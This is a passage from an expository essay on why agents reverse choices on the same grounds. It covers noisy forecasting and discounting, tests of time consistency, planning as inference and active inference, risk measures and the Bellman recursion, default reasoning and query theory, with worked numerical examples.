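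Some evidence suggests that better forecasting makes people and animals more patient. Gabaix and Laibson cite work by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract task on a screen, but very little when the same delays appeared in a foraging task. In an experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, people who had an hour to think before dividing a chore between now and later chose more patiently. However, in a field experiment by John and Orkin (2022), *Can Simple Psychological Interventions Increase Preventive Health Investment?*, training people to visualise the future appeared to improve their forecasts of how they would feel but had no statistically significant effect on their measured time preferences.

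### Choosing how precisely to simulate

Gabaix and Laibson's main model takes the noise at each delay as given. Gershman and Bhui (2020), in *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, let the agent reduce the noise by spending more mental effort, which is worth more when the reward is large. They measure effort as the amount of information R that the simulation provides. For normally distributed values, the noise per day σ_ε² and the information rate are related by

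R = ½ ln(1 + σ_u²/(σ_ε² · t))

Gershman and Bhui assume that the agent devotes more information to large rewards and less to distant ones, according to R = ½ ln(1 + β|r|/t). Here r is the size of the reward and β is the agent's sensitivity to it. Setting the two expressions equal gives σ_ε² = σ_u²/(β|r|), and so

k = 1/(β|r|)

The agent should therefore discount large rewards less steeply, as people usually do. Much of this result comes from the assumed formula for R, which already makes the agent think harder about larger rewards.

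With β = 0.1, k is 1 for a reward of 10 and 0.67 for a reward of 15. Five days before the smaller reward is due, the agent still prefers the 15 on average (3.00 against 1.67), but on the day it prefers the 10 (10 against 9.00). If both rewards are ten times as large, it prefers the 150 on average at both times, by 107 to 67 and then by 141 to 100. On this account, increasing both rewards can be enough to remove the average reversal.

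Gershman and Bhui tested the model on two existing data sets and a new one. The first came from a study by Ballard and colleagues, in which 1,382 people each considered one immediate sum between $20 and $2,000 and named the amount that would be equally attractive in a month. Some also had to justify their answer in two or three sentences. These people discounted less, especially when the sum was small, which fits the idea that large sums already get careful thought. Answers also varied less for larger sums and among people who justified them, as the model predicts. But each person answered only once, so the variation was between people and could partly reflect real differences in patience.

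The second data set contained 27 choices from each of 1,284 Mexican students. Gershman and Bhui's model, with two free parameters, fitted these choices better than quasi-hyperbolic discounting and several versions of hyperbolic discounting, which had three to five. The probability that it was the most common model among the students was above 0.99.

For the new experiment, 221 people recruited online chose between $1 immediately and larger sums, averaging about $5, after one to six months. The larger sums varied widely for one group and little for the other. The model predicts that choices become less random as rewards get larger, but that this effect weakens when rewards vary more. The experiment confirmed this, though the evidence was not strong (p < 0.05). Also as predicted, the variation in rewards did not detectably affect how strongly discounting depended on reward size. This time,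 however, a flexible hyperbolic model fit best, with a probability of 0.61.

All these choices were hypothetical. Nobody faced the same dated rewards again later, so the experiments support an account of discounting but did not test for the reversals that account is meant to explain.

### Learning or drawing again

Whether the patient forecaster reverses its decision on the same grounds depends on whether its later forecast keeps the information in the earlier one. The driver who gets close to the pothole has new evidence, because she can now see how large it is. Another agent might observe nothing new but forecast more accurately from the same file because it has fewer days left to simulate. If its later forecast contains all the information in the earlier one, as Gabaix and Laibson assume, the agent has added to its evidence and the change of choice is a form of learning.

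An agent that starts afresh each time may not become more accurate. Suppose the forecaster chooses between 10 and 15 twice, both times five days ahead, and forgets the first simulation before running the second. The second forecast is no more accurate than the first. The forecaster has a 46% chance of choosing the 10 each time, so its two choices will differ in about half of all cases. When they differ, the forecaster has reversed its choice on the same grounds, by chance. If it had kept both signals, it could have averaged them and halved the variance of the noise.

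These two cases leave different patterns in an agent's estimates. Someone who sees only a Bayesian's current belief cannot predict whether its next belief will be higher or lower, which is called the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns this property into a test for language models by regressing the change in belief on the initial belief over many questions and using the slope as the score. The expected slope is zero for a Bayesian. For the forgetful forecaster it is −(1 − D(t)), or −5/6 for a reward five days away, because an unusually high first estimate is mostly noise and the next one tends to be lower.

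He et al. had another model rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly a language model favoured a claim at the start and end of its reasoning. The questions covered future events, contested opinions from an online forum and whether a conference would accept a paper. The slope relating the change in rating to the initial rating was often positive, meaning that the models tended to move further towards whatever they had favoured at first. These models were therefore not simply learning. If they had been forgetting their earlier estimates and drawing new ones, the slopes would have been negative. Where the right answers were known, higher slopes went with less accurate predictions. A slope of zero would not have proved that the models were learning, since an agent that never changes its mind also has a slope of zero.

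### What revised choices can prove

Many studies, like Halevy's, ask people to choose in advance and then again later. In one by Read and van Leeuwen, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20% did so on the day. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that this pattern could come from perfectly consistent people as well as from people who give in to temptation.

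Strack and Taubinsky's 2021 working paper gives an example. On the day, each person has a 20% chance of feeling so full that the healthy snack is better by 5. Otherwise the unhealthy snack is better by 1. Someone who doesn't yet know how they will feel should choose the healthy snack, since 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38% of people don't know and the rest do, then about 50% choose the healthy snack in advance and 20% on the day. About 30% of people switch to the unhealthy snack, and nobody switches the other way. (The paper puts the switchers at 38%, but a fifth of the people who didn't know will turn out to feel full and keep the healthy snack.)

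The general result concerns single-peaked preferences, in which the options lie along a line and become less attractive as one moves away from a favourite in either direction. Any choice between two options qualifies. If a tester knows the agent's full ranking in advance and the exact distribution of its later rankings, and the agent may have received information in between, the tester can rule out time consistency only if there is a pair of options, x and y, for which the agent prefers x in advance but always prefers y later.

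Suppose an agent with two options chooses x in advance and later switches to y in 99% of cases. A consistent agent could behave this way if y is better by 1 in those cases and x is better by 100 in the other 1%. The expected gain is then 1.00 from x's better cases and 0.99 from y's, so x was the right choice in advance. Rankings don't show how much better one option is than another, so the tester can't exclude this explanation. The explanation fails if the agent switches every time, because there are then no cases in which x could have been much better. Strack and Taubinsky know of no choice-revision study that found a complete reversal.

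The size of an inconsistency is just as hard to measure. In another of their examples, people plan to do half of a task in the first of two periods but reduce this to 45% on average when the time comes. The same data imply a present-bias factor anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what the tester assumes people learned in between and on how quickly the effort becomes more unpleasant. A factor of 1 means no bias, and a factor above 1 means favouring the future. Adding data on who accepts a binding commitment doesn't settle which value is right.

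Strack and Taubinsky still see value in these studies. They think it unlikely to be a coincidence that most published reversals are towards immediate gratification. They also show that a tester can measure inconsistency by getting people to price the options in something whose value stays the same, such as a small sum of money paid much later. Suppose that, in advance, someone would give up $1 of this later money to have the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, they would give up $5 for it one time in five, and $1 to avoid it the other four times. Their average is $0.20 in favour of the healthy snack, whereas a consistent person's average would still be $1, because the martingale property applies to these prices as it does to beliefs.

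A tester can avoid part of the problem by controlling what an artificial agent learns between the two choices. If the agent has had no access to messages, tools or a memory that might have changed, new information can't explain a different answer. The tester still needs to repeat the question many times on each occasion, because an agent that samples its answers will sometimes reverse them by chance. A shift in how often it chooses each option would then suggest that the passage of time affected its choices. If the agent has been working in the meantime, Strack and Taubinsky's result applies in full, and even a large shift could come from a time-consistent agent.

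Asking for prices helps only if the tester uses a representative range of tasks. The patient forecaster values the 15 above the 10 by 0.48 on average five days ahead, but values the 10 above the 15 by 2.50 on the day. If a tester repeated only this pair, the agent would fail the pricing test, even though it is not impatient and correctly applies Bayes' rule to its prior. Over many pairs that matched its prior, the upward and downward changes in its valuations would cancel out.

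A common test given in one sitting could also misclassify the patient forecaster as a hyperbolic discounter. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) diagnoses hyperbolic discounting when a model prefers a smaller reward now to a larger one later, but prefers the larger one when both are far away. The forecaster's average estimates follow the same pattern. A tester could distinguish the forecaster from a sophisticated hyperbolic agent by offering to sell the agent being tested a restriction on its later choice. To distinguish the forecaster from a naive hyperbolic agent, the tester would also need to show the agent how its earlier plans turned out and then repeat the offer.

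## Choosing a plan by probabilistic inference

The patient forecaster uses Bayes' rule to estimate its rewards and then picks the larger estimate. Some agents also use Bayes' rule to make the choice, an approach researchers call planning as inference. Such an agent treats its course of action as an unknown, assumes that it has succeeded, and infers which course of action would best explain the success.

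Suppose an agent has to be at an office by nine. The train gets there in time with probability 0.9 and a taxi with probability 0.6. At first the agent thinks itself equally likely to take either. It then treats its punctual arrival as something it has observed and applies Bayes' rule:

P(train | in time) = (0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

The train is the more probable explanation, so the agent takes the train. The same method works for longer plans. *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference* (2017) describes planners that fix the starting state and the goal and infer the actions in between.

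Inferring a choice in this way does not by itself lead to reversals. Suppose the agent also decides in advance what to do if the railway cancels the train, by working out the probability of each alternative given both a cancellation and a punctual arrival. If the railway then cancels the train, the agent conditions on the same two events, and Bayes' rule gives the same answer regardless of the order in which it does so. As long as the agent keeps the same model of the world and the same standard of success, exact inference will lead it to the same plan.

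Many tasks have degrees of success. A common way to handle this is to make the imagined success more probable when the reward is higher, in proportion to exp(reward). This can make the agent too optimistic about chance. Suppose it can have a reward of 1 for sure or a one-in-four chance of 3, which is worth 0.75 on average. The sure reward gets a weight of e, or 2.72, and the gamble gets ¼e³ + ¾, or 5.77, so the agent gives the gamble a probability of 0.68. It also infers that the gamble pays off with a probability of 0.87, when the true chance is 0.25. Nuijten and de Vries (2026) avoid this in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* by holding the agent's model of the world fixed while it plans, so that it infers its actions but not the outcomes of chance events.

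### Expected free energy

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that comes from neuroscience. An active-inference agent prefers plans with a low expected free energy, which Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, define as

G(a) = Σ Q(s | a) · ln[Q(s | a)/C(s)] + Σ Q(s | a) · H[P(o | s)]

Here a is a sequence of actions, Q(s | a) is the agent's prediction of the states it will pass through, and C(s) is a target distribution describing how often it would like to be in each state. The first sum, the risk, measures how far the prediction is from the target and is zero when they match. The second sum, the ambiguity, is the uncertainty H that would remain about the observations o even if the agent knew the state. A plan that keeps the agent somewhere dark, where different states look alike, tends to have high ambiguity.

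An agent that tries to match a target may not choose the most rewarding plan. Suppose its target is to take 60% of its holidays at the beach and 40% in the mountains. A plan that guarantees the beach has a risk of ln(1/0.6) = 0.51, while a 60:40 lottery has a risk of zero, so the agent prefers the lottery even though it likes the beach more. To make such an agent pursue reward, Da Costa and colleagues make each state's target probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the reward in that state. As β grows, the target concentrates on the most rewarding states, until the agent ranks plans by average reward and uses the spread of future states only to break ties.

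An equivalent form of expected free energy replaces the ambiguity term with a bonus for information, so the agent explores without a separate instruction. Nuijten and de Vries tested this on four control problems in which an agent starts with no knowledge of how its environment works. On its tenth attempt at balancing a pendulum, the agent kept it upright 75% of the time. Without the information terms, it failed to reach the goal on its tenth attempt in three of the four problems, although random actions do reach it. The bonus for visiting a state shrinks as the agent learns about it. An agent may therefore choose an unfamiliar route on Monday and the familiar one on Friday, but its beliefs have changed in the meantime, so it has not reversed its choice on the same grounds.

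### When later steps confirm the plan

In *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) ask what makes the Bellman recursion possible. They consider an agent that chooses a policy π to maximise

F[J(h)], where the history h has the distribution P_π

P_π gives the probability of each history of states and actions under the policy. J scores a complete history, and F turns the distribution of scores into a single number. For an ordinary reward maximiser, J adds up the rewards and F takes the expected value of the total.

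The first condition concerns the dynamics. The agent needs a summary φ_D of the past that it can update step by step and that contains everything relevant to what happens next:

P(s_{t+1} | h_t, a_t) = K(s_{t+1} | φ_D(h_t), a_t)

Suppose a delivery robot plans to use the stairs if it finds the lift broken, but its summary of past events records only which floor it is on. Once it moves away from the broken lift, it has no record of the fault and may head back. The complete history always contains the information the plan depends on, but an agent that uses the complete history as its state never returns to the same state, so storing the value of each state saves little computation. When the agent can't observe the true state, the usual summary is its current belief about that state.

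The second condition is that the score can be built up one step at a time:

J(h) = ℓ₀ ⊕ ℓ₁ ⊕ ℓ₂ ⊕ …, where ℓ_t = ℓ(φ_R(h_t), a_t, s_{t+1})

The operation ⊕ is usually addition, and φ_R summarizes whatever in the past affects later scores. This condition fails if the robot earns a bonus for a day without late deliveries but keeps no record of whether it has been late. It then can't tell whether hurrying could still earn the bonus. Adding that record to the state makes the recursion valid again.

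The third condition is that F fits the way the other two break the problem into steps:

F[Z] = F[F[Z | Y]]

F[u ⊕ Y] = u ⊙ F[Y]

The first equation requires the agent to get the same value whether it evaluates a two-stage gamble all at once or evaluates the second stage first. The second lets it set aside a score u that is already certain, evaluate the rest, and combine the two with some operation ⊙. Ordinary averages satisfy both equations. If the first equation fails, the values the agent will assign at later steps don't combine to give the value it assigns now, so the choices that look best at each later step may not form the plan that looks best at the start.

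When all three conditions hold for a combined summary z, the value of following a policy satisfies

V(z) = F[ℓ ⊙ V(z′)]

where z′ is the summary one step later. To extend this to the best policy, Rosas and colleagues add the assumption that F and ⊙ are monotonic, so that improving some outcomes and worsening none never lowers the value. The agent can then find a plan that it will still rate best at every later step.

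All this assumes that the agent keeps the same J, which Alice and the gym member do not.

### A coin toss that changes the plan

An agent that never discounts can still abandon its plan if it penalizes variance. Suppose it scores a gamble as the mean minus 1.1 times the variance. It receives 2 if a coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, it chooses between a certain 0 and an even chance of 0 or 2.

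| Choice on tails | Mean in advance | Variance in advance | Score in advance | Score after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for sure | 1.0 | 1.00 | −0.100 | 0.0 |
| Even chance of 0 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.675 | −0.1 |

The agent plans in advance to gamble if the coin lands tails. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent takes the 0 instead. It has learned how the coin landed, but its plan already covered that case.

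The two scores differ because the total variance is the average variance within the branches plus the variance between the branches' means. Gambling on tails raises the first part from 0 to 0.5, but it also brings the average result on tails closer to the 2 that heads pays, which cuts the second part from 1 to 0.25. Once the coin has landed tails, only the variance within that branch is left, so the agent counts the variance that gambling adds and no longer counts the reduction between branches.

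The agent's final choice is also odd because the gamble can't pay less than the safe option's 0 and may pay 2. This score is therefore not monotonic either. But the reversal doesn't depend on the safe option being plainly worse than the gamble. If the safe option paid 0.05, the agent would still plan to gamble and then refuse.

This way of scoring gambles is common in finance, where investors weigh a portfolio's mean return against its variance. *Here, there and everywhere* calls it the standard example of time inconsistency, and *Who Are I* (2021) attributes the inconsistency of every such model to the variance term. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the general problem of optimising this score over many steps as still open.

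In this example, the agent could keep its plan by remembering one number, the original plan's mean of 1.5. The variance of a result X is the average of (X − c)² when c is the mean, and any other c makes that average larger. The agent can therefore score each payment as X − 1.1(X − 1.5)², which gives 1.725 for a payment of 2 and −2.475 for a payment of 0. After tails, the gamble averages −0.375, which is higher than −2.475, so the agent gambles as planned and is in effect a resolute chooser. *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023) describes a related technique that adds expected values to the system the agent is controlling.

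Alternatively, the agent could express its dislike of risk differently. Rosas and colleagues note that both equations of the third condition hold for the score

(1/β) · ln E[exp(βX)]

where E is the average and a negative β means that the agent dislikes risk. With β = −2.2, this is close to the mean minus 1.1 times the variance when the gamble is small. In the coin example, the agent would prefer gambling on tails both in advance (0.61 to 0.31) and after tails (0.31 to 0).

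Few other solutions of this kind are possible. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) cites a theorem about convex risk measures, a class of scores that never penalise diversification. Among those that depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes and are sensitive to every possible loss, the exponential score with constant risk aversion is the only time-consistent one. It plays much the same role for risk as Strotz's exponential discounting does for delay. The optimistic planner that weighted success by exp(reward) uses the same formula with β = 1, so it is time-consistent even though it overestimates its chances of good outcomes.

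Other measures of risk need more memory. An agent might consider only the average of its worst 5% of outcomes, which finance calls conditional value at risk. This measure generally fails the first equation of the third condition. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that adding the running total of rewards to the state fixes this.

A common formula for expected free energy has the same problem as the variance. Da Costa and colleagues compare the target with the predicted distribution over whole histories, but they also give an approximation that needs less computation, which makes a separate comparison for each date and adds up the results. Suppose a coin sends the holidaymaker to the beach on heads and lets it choose on tails. Before the toss, the approximation gives choosing the mountains on tails a risk of 0.02, because a 50:50 split is close to the 60:40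 target, and choosing the beach a risk of 0.51. After tails comes up, the mountains have a risk of 0.92 and the beach still has 0.51, so the holidaymaker switches to the beach. The reversal in this case comes from the approximation and not from planning by inference, since the full formula gives the beach the lower risk at both times. It does so because the risk of a whole history is the risk of its first step plus the average risk of what follows.

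### Plans that cannot respond to events

Another limitation of standard active inference is that it scores fixed sequences of actions. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) describes a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. Using invented numbers, suppose each passage is equally likely to be open, getting through is worth 10, getting stuck is worth 0, and a long, safe route is worth 6. "Enter, then go left" and "enter, then go right" are each worth 5 on average, so the agent takes the long route. But if it could see which passage was open before choosing between them, entering would be worth 10.

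Replanning at every step doesn't fully solve this. Once inside, the agent would see the open passage and take it, but it has to decide whether to enter before it can see anything, and at that point it still values entering at 5.

The standard method also counts sequences that the agent would never follow. It gives each sequence a weight of exp(−G), adds the weights of all sequences that begin with the same action, and chooses the action with the largest total. Suppose one first action can lead to two sequences with expected free energies of 1 and 5, and another can lead to two sequences with 1.5 each. The totals are 0.37 and 0.45, so the agent takes the second action even though the best sequence begins with the first. This problem fades as β grows, because the best sequence outweighs the rest, but the agent still can't plan to respond to events.

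Da Costa and colleagues call a policy Bellman-optimal if it is best from every situation, and no policy in the gym example was. They prove that the standard method finds a Bellman-optimal policy, in the limit of large β, when the agent plans one step ahead. The agent then chooses only one action, so there is no later action that could depend on what happens. At longer horizons the guarantee fails in general, though a fixed sequence of actions can be good enough in a predictable world. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) proves a version of this for marginal MAP, which chooses actions while averaging over everything else and gives the value of a fixed plan. The marginal MAP objective never exceeds the full planning objective, and the two are equal when the outcome of every action is certain.

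A bad plan of this kind differs from a reversal, though both can make an agent depart from its original intention. Suppose the long route is worth only 4. The agent enters intending to go left, finds the left passage blocked and goes right. By its original standard, this is an improvement, since taking whichever passage is open is worth 10 and always going left is worth 5. In the coin example, refusing the gamble lowers the score by the agent's original standard from 0.675 to −0.1. A tester who knows that standard can therefore tell the two cases apart by scoring the later choice against it. The original plan was poor if the change of mind scores better, but if it scores worse and the agent calculated correctly, the standard has changed or is inconsistent.

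### Sophisticated inference

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, replace fixed sequences with a recursion. In a world where the agent can observe the state, the expected free energy of its next action is

G(a_t | s_t) = risk of s_{t+1} + average of G(a_{t+1} | s_{t+1})

where a_{t+1} is the action that minimises G in whichever state the agent reaches. The agent works backwards from the last decision. When it can't observe the state directly, it makes the same calculation using the beliefs it would hold after each possible observation. "Sophisticated" here means that the agent has beliefs about its own later beliefs, a broader sense than the economists' use of the word for planners like Beth.

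Friston and colleagues describe a slot machine with three arms. Either the left or the right arm wins and the other loses, and the player can't switch between them after pulling one. The middle arm pays nothing but shows which of the others wins. For any fixed sequence of pulls, a win is as likely as a loss. An unsophisticated agent still pulls the middle arm because it values the information. A sophisticated agent also foresees that it can then pick the winning arm, so it chooses the middle arm with more confidence.

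The maze in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* tests these two abilities separately. An agent can take a safe reward of 0.33, or try for a goal in one of two places, where the right place gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives −1. It can visit a cue that reveals where the goal is, but then restarts from one of five places at random. If it makes the same move wherever it restarts, it has a one-in-five chance of reaching the goal, for an average reward of −0.6. If it chooses its move after seeing where it is, it can get the full reward of 1. Nuijten and de Vries found that agents needed both a reason to visit the cue and the ability to make later actions depend on later states. Their agents without an information bonus ignored the cue, but a reward maximiser that planned over its own future beliefs would visit it because doing so raises its expected reward.

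Da Costa and colleagues prove that the recursive method is Bellman-optimal over any finite number of steps. The theorem assumes the agent knows the reward in each state and the probability of every result of every action, and that β goes to infinity. If the agent can't observe the state, its inferences about the state must also be exact. Friston and colleagues' version departs from these conditions by sampling each action, with better actions more likely, so two runs from the same beliefs can differ.

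Recursion also makes the agent in the holiday example consistent, because it adds up the risks that the agent will actually face after the coin lands. It would make the variance-averse agent consistent too. That agent would foresee that it will refuse the gamble on tails, so it would plan to refuse from the start. Like Beth on her way to the cafe, it would keep its plan but miss the one it most wanted, which scores 0.675 in advance rather than −0.1.

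The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference*, consider an agent with 8 actions, 100 hidden states and 15 steps to plan. Scoring every fixed sequence takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations, and the full recursive search takes about 3.5 × 10⁴³. Friston and colleagues therefore abandon any branch whose probability falls below a threshold such as 1/16. The plan is then no longer guaranteed to be optimal, since a highly preferred outcome may lie on an abandoned branch. The agent may also change its plan later, even if its preferences are consistent. A branch with a probability of 1/20 at the start may become likely once its first event has happened, and the agent then searches it for the first time.

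Paul and colleagues instead work backwards and store the result for each observation, action and date in a table. The work grows only in proportion to the number of steps, states and actions. With 100 distinct observations, the example above would need about 12,000 entries. The table works well when each observation reveals the state. When it doesn't, two agents with the same current observation can have good reason to hold different beliefs because of what they saw earlier. The table gives them the same entry, so it contains too little information to satisfy the first of Rosas and colleagues' conditions.

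## Deriving a preference from reasons

The planners described so far calculated a value for each option or plan and compared the results. The purchasing assistant had no such values for its two suppliers, so it had to work out a preference from A's better record and B's lower price. An agent that ranks options this way can reach opposite rankings from the same reasons, even if it doesn't discount the future and makes no logical mistake.

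### Two defaults with no priority between them

A default is a rule that an agent follows unless it has a reason not to. Suppose the assistant has two:

- A has the better record, so prefer A, unless you already prefer B.
- B is cheaper, so prefer B, unless you already prefer A.

Doyle (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, calls a rule of this kind a simple reason. He would write the first one as

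{A has the better record} without {prefer B} gives {prefer A}

A simple reason adds its conclusion when the agent holds everything in the first set and nothing in the second. In Raymond Reiter's better-known default logic, a rule applies when it is consistent to assume that no exception holds. Doyle preferred his own test because checking consistency is much harder computationally than checking whether an item is present.

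The assistant can't coherently prefer each supplier to the other, so exactly two sets of conclusions satisfy both defaults. Both sets contain the facts, but one adds a preference for A, which blocks the second default, and the other adds a preference for B, which blocks the first. The facts alone don't satisfy the defaults, because both would still apply.

A reasoner that stops at the first acceptable set it finds will choose A if it starts with quality and B if it starts with price. If nothing fixes the order, as when a language model happens to generate one reason before the other, the reasoner can choose A on Monday and B on Friday without breaking any rule that applied on either day.

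A more cautious reasoner accepts only the conclusions that both sets contain. It has no preference between A and B on Monday or Friday, so it never reverses, but it also gives the manager no recommendation. It can still settle easier questions. For example, it would rule out a third supplier that was more expensive and less reliable than both A and B.

*Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) applies this caution to agents that know only some of their own preferences and have to revise them. Suppose an agent prefers a to b and b to c, and then comes to prefer c to a. It can't keep all three preferences, because they form a circle, but it can restore order by reversing either of the old ones. Reversing the preference for b over c gives the ranking c, a, b, and reversing the preference for a over b gives b, c, a. Option b therefore ends up last or first depending on which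 of two equally small changes the agent makes. The paper's method keeps only what the two revisions have in common, so the agent still prefers c to a but no longer has any view about b.

They reduce the number of such ties by making some preferences easier to give up than others. A traveller might prefer day flights to night flights, and prefer a stopover only when flying by day. The stopover preference depends on the flight-time preference, so the traveller should give it up first when giving up either would be enough. This doesn't help with a, b and c, because neither of the old preferences depends on the other.

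Cadilhac and colleagues also describe a smoker who prefers smoking to not smoking, and peace to being nagged by her friends. She believes they will nag her if she smokes, so her favourite outcome, smoking in peace, is unrealistic. She can realistically either smoke and be nagged or not smoke and have peace. Each outcome satisfies only one of her preferences, so the model does not settle whether she should smoke. She then decides that peace matters more, and adopts a new preference for not smoking when this would bring peace. With this preference added, it follows in the model that she should not smoke. Her original preferences would also have allowed her to resolve the conflict the other way.

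### When different reasons are active

An agent can have a settled view of how quality compares with price and still reverse its choice, if it sometimes considers only one of them. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, give a model of this. A property is a characteristic that an option either has or lacks. The agent's motivational state M is the set of properties that influence its preferences at the moment. Its weighing relation ≥ ranks combinations of properties. In state M, the agent finds x at least as good as y exactly when

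{properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

In one example, an agent chooses between cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. It ranks a cake that is both first, then one that is only healthy, then one that is only sweet, then one that is neither. The table shows how the agent compares the cake that is only healthy with the one that is only sweet.

| Active properties | What counts for the sweet cake | What counts for the healthy cake | Preference |
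|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet and healthy | Sweet | Healthy | Healthy cake |
| Healthy only | Nothing | Healthy | Healthy cake |
| Sweet only | Sweet | Nothing | Sweet cake |
| Neither | Nothing | Nothing | Indifferent |

The agent switches to the sweet cake when it stops thinking about health, although the cakes and its weighing relation stay the same. Similarly, an assistant that ranks reliability above cheapness will recommend A whenever it considers reliability, but B if it considers only price. Unlike the assistant with two defaults, this one has a priority, so it would give the same answer every time if it always considered both properties.

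The model rules out some kinds of switch. Dietrich and List prove that, under a mild assumption about which motivational states are possible, a single weighing relation can account for all of an agent's preferences if and only if two conditions hold. First, the agent must be indifferent between options that have the same active properties. Second, if a new property becomes active and neither option has it, the agent's preference between them must stay the same. If thinking about a safety certificate that neither supplier has makes the assistant switch from A to B, for example, no weighing relation can explain the switch. A property that both suppliers have may still change the preference. If both are new to the company, thinking about this could make reliability count for more.

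A tester who sees only a single switch in preference can nearly always explain it by supposing that some property became active. To get predictions from the model, Dietrich and List add a function that gives the motivational state for each observable context, such as the framing of the question. Weaker assumptions also have testable consequences. For instance, if no more than three properties can be active at once, the agent can sort its options into at most eight ranks.

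The assistant's file contains both properties on both days. If the grounds of a decision are all the reasons available to the agent, selecting some of them is part of the inference procedure, and the assistant has reversed its decision on the same grounds. Dietrich and List also offer an interpretation in which the agent has stable preferences over the options as it perceives them. On that interpretation, the assistant's description of the options has changed, and so have its grounds. The first interpretation fits the manager's complaint better, since he supplied the same file twice.

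Dietrich and List argue that new information can't explain all such changes. An agent whose preferences changed only through learning would, like the patient forecaster, have no reason to restrict its later choices. But a man with an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he predicts that, once inside, he would find wine appealing enough to prefer drinking. They add that learning permanently rules out possibilities, so it can't easily explain somebody who keeps switching back and forth. This second argument is weaker, because mixed evidence that rules nothing out can also make an agent switch repeatedly. It works best when the agent receives no evidence between switches.

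Like Beth, the man avoids a choice that he expects to make badly. But sometimes it is better to let one's preferences change. Cadilhac and colleagues discuss two cases from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In one, someone wants to book an expensive holiday and could sleep on it first, with an even chance of no longer thinking it worth the price. In the other, someone at a market wants to buy nothing and could stop to listen to the hawkers, with an even chance of being talked into a purchase. It seems sensible to sleep on the holiday and ignore the hawkers, yet both decisions have the same structure, since each person can either act on the present preference or wait and perhaps lose it. Cadilhac and colleagues distinguish the cases by adding a preference for acting on reason over acting on impulse. In Dietrich and List's terms, the agent needs a standard for which properties ought to motivate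 it, so that it can tell whether its preferences are likely to improve or get worse.

### The order in which people recall reasons

Psychologists have tested whether the order in which people think of reasons affects their choices. According to query theory, people answer a question such as "Should I wait for a larger reward?" by asking themselves two simpler ones in turn: why take the reward now, and why wait? They first look for reasons to accept whatever will happen if they do nothing. Thinking of these makes opposing reasons harder to recall, so they end up with more reasons for the option they considered first.

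*Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice* (Weber, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) reports three experiments on this theory. In the first, 176 volunteers chose when to receive an Amazon gift certificate. Half could have $50 that day or exchange it for a larger sum in three months. The other half could have $75 in three months or exchange it for a smaller sum that day. They all listed their thoughts before choosing, and one volunteer, selected in advance, actually received a certificate.

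People asked to delay a certificate were less patient than people who could bring one forward. Their choices, converted to an annual rate, implied that $1 in a year's time was worth 34 cents to them, compared with 57 cents for the other group. The people asked to delay also listed more thoughts in favour of having the money now (39% of their thoughts, against 28%) and tended to list those thoughts earlier. The number and position of these thoughts statistically explained part of the difference in patience.

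In the second experiment, Weber and colleagues asked 112 people for reasons to take the money now and reasons to wait, and varied which they asked for first. The table gives the average value today of $1 received in a year.

| Offer | Reasons to take it now came first | Reasons to wait came first |
|---|---|---|
| Delay $50 | $0.28 | $0.41 |
| Bring $75 forward | $0.48 | $0.63 |

When people listed reasons in the natural order for their offer under query theory, the two groups differed widely, at 28 and 63 cents. In the opposite order, the figures were 41 and 48 cents, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Each row of the table covers one offer, and in both rows people were more patient when they listed reasons to wait first. However, the researchers tested for significant differences only between the two offers, not between the two orders within an offer.

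Because people might have listed thoughts to justify a choice they had already made, the third experiment replaced the list with an indirect test of which thoughts came to mind easily. Its results also supported the theory. Hardisty and Weber (2011), in *Asymmetric Discounting of Gains and Losses*, found that reversing the natural order of thoughts removed the difference between delaying and bringing forward for losses as well as gains. *Attribute latencies causally shape intertemporal decisions* found a similar effect for the order in which people see information. They became more patient when they saw the amount of a reward before its delay, and less patient when they saw the delay first.

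Weber's experiments are good evidence that the order in which people consider reasons can change their choice when the offer stays the same. But each participant considered one offer once, so the experiments compared different people and did not record anyone reversing a decision. The effect is also smaller than it would be in a reasoner that stopped at the first argument it found, because most people thought of reasons on both sides.

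Poor memory alone does not seem to make choices inconsistent. In *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*, people saw a cube and later chose which of five others was closest to it in orientation. After a longer wait, they remembered the first cube less accurately, but their choices were no less consistent. *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* examined a reversal in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Giving people a written record of their earlier choices did not reduce these reversals, and giving them distracting tasks in between did not increase them. Both studies tested whether people remembered the options, whereas query theory is about which reasons come to mind first.

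### What reasoning can repair

An agent that noticed its own reversals might hope to remove them by reasoning more carefully. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, examine what reasoning can achieve, using a formal version of the philosopher John Broome's account. In this model, an agent's mind at a given time is a set C of attitudes, such as beliefs, preferences and intentions. A reasoning rule consists of some premise attitudes P and a conclusion c. Applying it gives

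C ∪ {c} if C contains all of P, and C otherwise

Reasoning can therefore add attitudes but never remove them. Dietrich and colleagues ask which requirements of rationality an agent can meet through such reasoning, whatever attitudes it starts with.

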